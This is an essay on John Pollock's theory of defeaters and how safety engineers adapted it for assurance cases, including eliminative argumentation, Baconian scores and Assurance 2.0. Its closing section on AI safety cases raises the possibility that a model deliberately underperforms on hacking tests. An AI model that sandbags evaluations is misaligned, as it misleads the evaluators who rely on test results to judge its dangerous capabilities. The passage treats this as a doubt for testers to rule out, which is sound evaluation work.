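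Pollock's own medical example is harder to explain away. Herman's symptoms and one positive test give a probability of 0.7 that he is lactose intolerant, and the same symptoms and a different positive test give 0.75. Nobody has measured the probability when both tests are positive. Pollock granted that most people would find two positive results more convincing than one, but he refused to add the arguments together because a reasoner would first have to check that they were independent, and that check might never end. This is a good reason for a program to be cautious, but a doctor who ignored the second test would be ignoring relevant evidence.

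Pollock came to doubt the 1995 rule that a defeater has no effect if it is weaker than the argument it attacks. Suppose a weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time predicts rain, and Smith, who goes by his sore bunion and is right 80% of the time, predicts no rain. The forecast still seems worth believing, but less so than before. If Smith were right 89% of the time, the forecast would hardly be worth believing. Under the 1995 rule, it would keep its full strength in both cases.

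In 2001 Pollock proposed subtracting the defeater's strength from the argument's, so that a defeater of 0.7 would reduce a conclusion of 0.8 to 0.1. The formula depends on his assumption that strengthening both sides equally doesn't change the result, and he gave little argument for this assumption. He also came to accept that several defeaters can sometimes together defeat an argument that none could defeat alone. He was never quite sure of the details, and in the late paper he endorsed his account of weak defeaters only "provisionally".

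### The dispute with Bayesians

Bayesians hold that degrees of justification obey the laws of probability, and that people should revise them by calculating how probable each belief is given the new evidence. Pollock's main objection was that, on this view, a pollster who is 99% sure of each of her hundred answers is only 37% sure that they are all correct.

Kyburg accepted this consequence. He held that inferring "P and Q" from P and Q taken separately is a fallacy, which he called "conjunctivitis". Pollock answered that the same reasoning would rule out nearly every deduction from several premises unless the reasoner calculated probabilities at each step.

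A better reply for the Bayesian is that the pollster can report nearly the same thing with great confidence. Suppose she has recorded 79 people as preferring product A. The probability that at most three of her hundred records are wrong is about 0.98, so she can be at least that confident that the true number is between 76 and 82. Similarly, suppose someone counts a hundred apples and is 95% sure of each that it is an apple. If one identification in twenty really is wrong, about five of the objects are not apples, so it is sensible to be 95% confident only that there are at least 91. Pollock thought this conclusion ridiculous, but it seems absurd because nobody is that unsure about apples.

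Whether a conclusion survives depends on how many errors it can tolerate. A girder with a safety margin may hold even if a few of the hundred measurements are slightly off. If a railway crossing is safe only when a hundred independent assumptions all hold, and each has a probability of 0.99, there is about a 63% chance that at least one fails. The weakest-link rule gives both conclusions a strength of 0.99, which dangerously overstates the case for the crossing's safety.

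Pollock also argued that no reasoner could store all the probabilities a Bayesian needs. With only 300 beliefs, there are about 10^90 probabilities of one belief given some combination of the others, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Bayesian networks avoid most of this storage by recording only the direct dependencies between propositions. Someone still has to identify those dependencies, and in a safety case that can be the hardest part.

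### Justified so far and warranted in the limit

OSCAR, Pollock's computer reasoner, alternates between building arguments and recomputing which of them are undefeated. Each inference may support a new conclusion, defeat an old one or restore a defeated one. When OSCAR has to act, it uses whatever conclusions are undefeated at that moment.

Pollock called a conclusion justified if it is undefeated by the reasoning done so far, and warranted if it would remain undefeated after all the reasoning possible from the same starting information. A conclusion can lose its justification without any new evidence. For example, a reviewer may notice on a second reading of a safety file that two of its test reports contradict each other. The conclusion that relied on them was justified until then, but it was never warranted, because both reports were already in the file.

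A sophisticated reasoner cannot wait until it knows that a conclusion is warranted, even though waiting would be safer. A warranted conclusion must at least not be refutable by logic alone, and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can settle this in every case, so a program that waited for confirmation might wait for ever. OSCAR therefore acts on conclusions that it may later have to withdraw, and Pollock thought that people have to do the same.

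The distinction weakens another of Pollock's arguments against the Bayesians. Under the laws of probability, every necessary truth has a probability of 1. Pollock argued that if degrees of justification were probabilities, mathematicians would therefore have been fully justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it, which they plainly were not. But a Bayesian can say that the laws of probability describe an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every logical consequence. Pollock's notion of warrant relies on a similar ideal, and Fermat's conjecture was warranted before Wiles in much the same sense.

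### Whether people accept reinstatement

Pollock tested his rules against his own intuitions about examples. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, instead collected judgments from 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person received 18 short problems. One set began with the argument that Mary does not limit her phone use and so has a large phone bill. The defeater was that she has a speech disorder and therefore does limit it. The reply was that she is a singer and so has no speech disorder. Participants rated the original conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

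Average confidence was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 once the defeater appeared, and 5.2 after the reply. So people do reinstate conclusions, but not completely. The shortfall was statistically significant, and none of the rules above predicts it. The researchers suggested that hearing one objection, even an answered one, prompts people to think of others. Their own check points to a simpler explanation, that people still thought the objection might be right and so had good reason not to return to full confidence. When 18 other people rated how far they believed the defeaters' conclusions, reading the replies to the defeaters lowered the average only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. The experiment also did not test undercutting in Pollock's sense, because the defeaters attacked premises, such as the claim that Mary does not limit her phone use.

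A second study, with 47 people, compared ordinary reinstatement with a "floating" kind, in which two replies contradict each other but either would defeat the objection. For example, the objection might depend on Cody's being a bird, while one reply says that Cody is a rabbit and the other that Cody is a cat. Under grounded semantics the original conclusion stays defeated, because neither reply is accepted. Under preferred semantics, and so under Pollock's 1995 rule, the conclusion is reinstated, because Cody is not a bird either way. Rahwan and colleagues found that confidence again recovered only partly in both groups, and they detected no difference between the groups. This favours the 1995 rule over the 1987 one, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

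Rahwan and colleagues concluded that when a program argues with a person, it may be better for the program not to raise an objection, even if it has a good answer ready. The writer of a safety case cannot follow that advice, because reviewers need to see the objections to check the answers.

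## How to use defeaters in a safety case, and what engineers changed

Engineers wanted to find the objections to a safety case before an accident revealed them, and to report how far the search had got. They used Pollock's kinds of defeater to find objections, but looked outside his work for a way to report their progress.

Tim Kelly of the University of York, who invented a widely used notation for drawing safety cases, seems to have been the first to use defeaters in reviewing them. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015) report in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* that in the last stage of his review method, the reviewer attacks the argument by rebutting or undercutting it. They trace both kinds of attack to Toulmin's model rather than to Pollock. But Toulmin used "rebuttal" for any exceptional condition that defeats an argument, so his model alone does not explain the division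 into two kinds.

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, cites a late survey chapter by Pollock for rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and Prakken for undermining ones. It illustrates all three with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. Harry may have renounced his citizenship (rebutting). His parents may have been foreigners who were not legally settled in Bermuda, in which case birth there would not be enough (undercutting). Or he may have been born in London (undermining).

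Engineers combined Pollock's defeaters with eliminative induction, in which a hypothesis gains support as investigators rule out the ways it could be false. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it in the 1970s. In the resulting method, eliminative argumentation, engineers build confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and showing that each is false.

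### Scoring a program with four blocks

Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a program made of four blocks of instructions. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time the faulty instruction runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds. They list eight doubts about the claim.

| Kind | Doubts | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
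| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 1, in block 2, in block 3, in block 4. | 3 of 4 |
| Undercutting | Even if every block has run successfully, a block might contain an egregious error. | 1 of 1 |
| Undermining | The test was wrongly judged a success; the results are for another version; the record of which blocks ran is wrong. | 0 of 3 |

Block 3 never ran, so the doubt about it remains. The three undermining doubts also remain, because nobody has checked them yet. The definition of "egregious" rules out the undercutting doubt. Four of the eight doubts have been eliminated, which is called a Baconian probability of 4/8.

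The score measures how much of the planned checking somebody has done, not how likely the claim is to be true, so it is not a probability in the ordinary sense. A score of 2/4 can't be reduced to 1/2, because 1/2 would mean that one doubt out of two had gone. Suppose that one block in a thousand contains an egregious error. Before any test, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of such errors, and the test raises this to 99.9%. The same test raises the score for the rebutting doubts from 0/4 to 3/4.

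The score also depends on how the analyst divides the claim. The program has two paths, and the test follows one. If the analyst argues that neither path contains an egregious error, there are only two rebutting doubts, and the test eliminates one. The score is then 1/2 instead of 3/4, although the program and the test are the same and one doubt remains either way. Goodenough and colleagues gave this example themselves to warn against comparing scores.

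One of the four points in 4/8 is also questionable, because it counts a doubt about a rule that is true by definition. In Pollock's theory nothing can undercut a conclusive reason, so that doubt was never real. Leaving it out of both counts makes the score 3/7. Since the scheme gives every inference rule at least one undercutting defeater, an analyst could raise a score by adding steps that cannot fail.

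### Doubts that change kind with the wording

The first undermining doubt in the table is that the "test oracle", the means of deciding whether a test passed, is wrong. It counts as undermining because the evidence is stated as "the test succeeds", which could be false if the oracle is wrong. If the evidence were stated as "the oracle reported success", a wrong oracle would not make it false, and the same doubt would instead undercut the step from the report to the success.

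The three researchers classed similar doubts as undercutting in one example and undermining in another. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein discuss the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The evidence is that a design review found no ambiguities, and they treat a deficient review as an undercutting defeater. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), Goodenough considers a tool that inspects program code without running it. The evidence is "analysis results showing no statically detectable coding errors", and he treats a tool that misses some errors as an undermining defeater. In both cases a search may have missed something. The class differs because the first piece of evidence records what the reviewers found, while the second is worded as if it recorded what the code contains. As with the contractor's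 report, it is safer to record only what was found.

Reviewers can find the categories hard to apply. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried a five-way version, which splits undercutting into three types, on a draft safety case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. The safety part of the case had more than 600 elements, including 96 claims, and the review produced 127 defeaters. The reviewer soon found that searching freely worked better than following the list of types. Some defeaters also changed class on closer inspection. A scenario in which a claim failed looked like a rebuttal until analysis showed that the inference rule was incomplete for that setting. This was one review of one unfinished case, but it suggests looking for doubts first, then classifying them to work out what would answer each one.

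### What changed on the way from Pollock

The engineers kept Pollock's names and changed much of what lay behind them.

| | Pollock | Goodenough and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A defeater is | a reason that the reasoner actually has | a possibility that somebody should check |
| A rebutting defeater | supports denying the conclusion, perhaps weakly | makes the claim certainly false |
| Before any objection | the conclusion stands | confidence is zero |
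| Several defeaters | differ in strength | count equally |
| Arguments that defeat each other | need a rule | are set aside |

The change in the first row explains the one in the third. In Pollock's example of the red object, the possibility of red lighting defeats nothing unless the observer has a reason to think that the lights are red. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the possibility as a doubt at once, and they give the claim no credit for ruling it out until somebody has checked the lights. A successful test therefore supports the claim only if it eliminates a doubt on the list.

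This change makes sense for safety work, because if a claim stood until somebody found a reason against it, a developer could protect the claim by not looking for one. But possible doubts never run out, so Goodenough and colleagues stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible. They then accept the claim because nobody has a reason to doubt it, which is Pollock's presumption again, but applied only after a search for doubts.

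The stricter definition of rebutting is harder to justify. Suppose a driver thinks she saw the crossing barrier up as a train went by, but the light was poor. For Pollock, her report is a weak rebutting defeater. Under the 2012 definition it is not a rebutting defeater, because she may be mistaken, and it doesn't attack the simulator evidence or the inference from it. Goodenough later added ways to handle such counterevidence. The developers can fix the system, restrict the claim or show that the report is wrong. They can also accept the report and "uneliminate" a defeater, in this case the possibility that the barrier fails in service. In his slides, he describes this as lowering the probability that the defeater has been eliminated, which brings weighing evidence back into a method based on counting eliminated defeaters.

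Goodenough and colleagues also require each defeater to belong to exactly one kind, which avoids counting it twice but can hide some of its effects. Their 2013 paper classifies "Tweety is a penguin" only as a rebutting defeater for "Tweety can fly", although it also undercuts the argument that Tweety can fly because birds generally can.

They set aside the interplay of argument and counterargument because a safety case gathers support for one claim instead of choosing among rival conclusions. But eliminating a defeater takes an argument, and that argument can fail too. In the keypad case, the design review is meant to rule out ambiguous markings, but the reviewers may not have seen the current design. The method handles such chains of doubts well, but it has no rule for a circle, such as two test reports that each give a reason to distrust the other.

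The keypad claim scores 4|6, in the notation Goodenough and colleagues adopted in 2013 so that people would not read the score as a fraction. The two remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users and may not have used it in typical conditions. Goodenough and colleagues are right that these doubts matter more than the total, because a manager can work out what to test next from the doubts but not from the score.

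### What a count of doubts is worth

In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) argues that the count is not what Cohen meant by Baconian probability. Cohen ordered the tests for a given type of hypothesis from most to least threatening, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed the fourth test had therefore also passed the third, and was better supported than one that had failed the fourth. These scores are ranks, so adding them together makes no sense.

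A list of defeaters has no such order. Graydon imagines two doubts about a claim about software that rests on test results. The testers may have tested the wrong version, or a random memory fault may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives the same score, 1|2, but only the first is worth worrying about. The three researchers had answered this sort of objection by saying that a developer would not list trivial doubts. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as with the blocks and paths. He recommends renaming the count and telling readers that nobody has shown it to be a valid measure.

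He also describes a later proposal, by Duan and colleagues, that converts the counts into a statistical distribution. Under this proposal, eliminating eight doubts out of ten justifies more confidence than eliminating four out of five. But the first leaves two doubts open and the second leaves one, so anyone who follows the advice to look at what remains could have more confidence in the second.

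Other numerical measures of confidence are no better. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques, which did not include counting defeaters. Most were based on networks of probabilities or on theories that represent belief and uncertainty separately. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own examples and found implausible results for nine of the twelve. In some, the overall figure stayed high even though evidence was missing or indicated danger. They had no worked example to alter for two of the other three techniques, and the example for the third was unsuitable. Only two of the twelve came with any empirical assessment, one an experiment with 31 Master's students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation of the technique.

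### Defeaters of defeaters in Assurance 2.0

A more recent method, Assurance 2.0, brings back part of what the 2012 report set aside. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, start from a positive argument for the claim and let anybody attach a defeater to any part of it. The defeater can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates it, the claim it affects and every claim that rests on that one count as "unsupported", a third value beside true and false. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developers must change the argument or the system, or accept the problem as a small "residual risk". If it refutes the defeater, the original argument stands, and the record of the dispute stays in the file for later reviewers.

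One way to refute a defeater is with another defeater, which restores support for the original claim, as in Pollock's reinstatement. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which this only partly succeeds. An electrician argues that a new light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are. The first defeater is that this is not enough, because any of the three might work now but fail soon. A second defeater refutes this for the bulb, which is a long-life LED. Nothing refutes it for the switch or the wiring, so the first defeater stays open and the electrician has to extend the argument to cover future failures.

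The second defeater here is "exact", meaning that its claim negates the claim it points to. If "the bulb has a long life" is true, then "the bulb works now but will soon wear out" is false. An ordinary defeater can only make a claim unsupported, because it may give no reason to think the claim false. An exact defeater resembles Pollock's rebutting defeater, but it is the denial of a claim rather than a reason for denying it. Exact defeaters also allow eliminative argumentation inside Assurance 2.0, in which the safety case's author attaches "the system is unsafe" to "the system is safe" and then refutes every way it could be unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments, but they cite reports that the eliminative style has worked on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

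They considered using a defeasible logic such as Pollock's and decided against it. Such logics are designed for working out what to believe when information conflicts, but developers who find a conflict in a safety case should resolve it. This is a good reason for most of a project's life, because an engineer can usually delay, run another test or redesign the part, while OSCAR had to act on whatever it had concluded so far. If two test reports discredit each other, the claim is unsupported until somebody finds out which is wrong. The reason is weaker on the day of release, when somebody has to decide which open doubts are small enough to accept. That decision involves weighing arguments, and the three-valued scheme doesn't help with it.

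### The standard of indefeasibility

An Assurance 2.0 case is finished when it gives "indefeasible" confidence in its main claim. This means the developers are confident that the claim is true and that they haven't overlooked any doubt that could change their minds. Rushby (2017) took the idea from recent work in epistemology.

Indefeasibility is a stricter standard than Pollock's warrant, because an indefeasible conclusion must also survive new information. Nobody can show that a claim based on tests and inspections will do so. Rushby concedes that, realistically, the standard is being unable to imagine any evidence that would change the belief, which is easier to meet for people who imagine fewer possibilities. Indefeasibility works better as an instruction to keep searching for defeaters than as a description of what a finished case has achieved.

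Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the judgement may be wrong, and they let developers attach probabilities to it. By default, the doubt about a claim is the sum of the doubts about everything that directly supports it. For the crossing that depends on a hundred assumptions, each with a probability of 0.99, the doubts add up to 100%, which leaves no confidence. That overstates the doubt if the assumptions are independent, but unlike Pollock's weakest-link rule, adding doubts never understates it, even when the assumptions depend on one another. Bloomfield and colleagues use the result to decide where more work is needed, not whether the system is safe.

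### Whether deductive steps leave anything to undercut

Under Assurance 2.0, authors should make the steps between claims deductive. The supporting claims, together with a "sideclaim" that states whatever else the step needs, must guarantee the claim above them. In the electrician's argument, the sideclaim is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all that matters. Since nothing can undercut a deductive step, this rule seems to turn every undercutting defeater into an attack on a premise.

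It does for those steps. The objection that the light may soon fail attacks the sideclaim here, though it would have undercut a looser argument. Even a defeater aimed at the step itself attacks a premise, because Bloomfield and colleagues treat each step as a logical premise of the whole argument. The rule helps by making authors write down their assumptions. A sideclaim such as "nothing else matters" gives critics a sentence to attack, although the list of exceptions remains endless.

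Undercutting still applies at the lowest level of the argument, where claims rest directly on evidence. Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about what somebody measured from a claim about what the measurement means, and the step between them need not be deductive. The doubt about the test oracle belongs at this step, because a bad oracle undercuts the inference from "the oracle reported success", which is the measurement, to "the program works", which is what the measurement is supposed to mean.

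To judge such a step, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest measures such as one that the statistician I. J. Good proposed:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

This measure compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how probable it is if C is false. Suppose the claim is that the crossing controller never fails, and the only alternative is that it fails once in 1,000 approaches. A perfect controller is certain to pass 5,000 trials, while the faulty one has less than a 1% chance, so the measure is about 5 (in natural logarithms). If the alternative is a controller that fails once in 10,000 approaches, which has a 61% chance of passing, the measure is only 0.5. If the engineers adjusted the controller until it passed those same trials, even a bad controller would probably pass, so the measure falls to nearly zero.

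When the measure is near zero, the claim is unsupported, and when it is strongly negative, the claim is false. These two cases correspond closely to undercutting and rebutting. Good's measure also shows how badly an undercutting defeater damages the step, which Pollock's definition leaves out.

### An example from AI

AI developers have also begun to write safety cases, and a common type of argument in them depends heavily on steps of this kind. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, because it failed every task in a set of hacking tests. A confirmed attack by a novice who used the model would rebut the claim. Testing an older version by mistake would undermine the evidence.

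The most worrying doubts are undercutting ones. The testers may not have known how to get the best work out of the model, or the model may have deliberately performed below its ability. In either case a capable model would also have failed the tests, so the failures are weak evidence of what the model can't do. More tests of the same sort would not help, just as another 5,000 runs of the same simulated approaches would not help the railway engineers. The developer needs evidence about whether failing the tests shows a lack of ability. For example, the testers could train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its scores jump. If they do, the original failures were a poor guide to the model's abilities. If they do not, the doubt is weaker, but a critic can still raise a defeater-defeater by asking whether the training was good enough to reveal a hidden ability.
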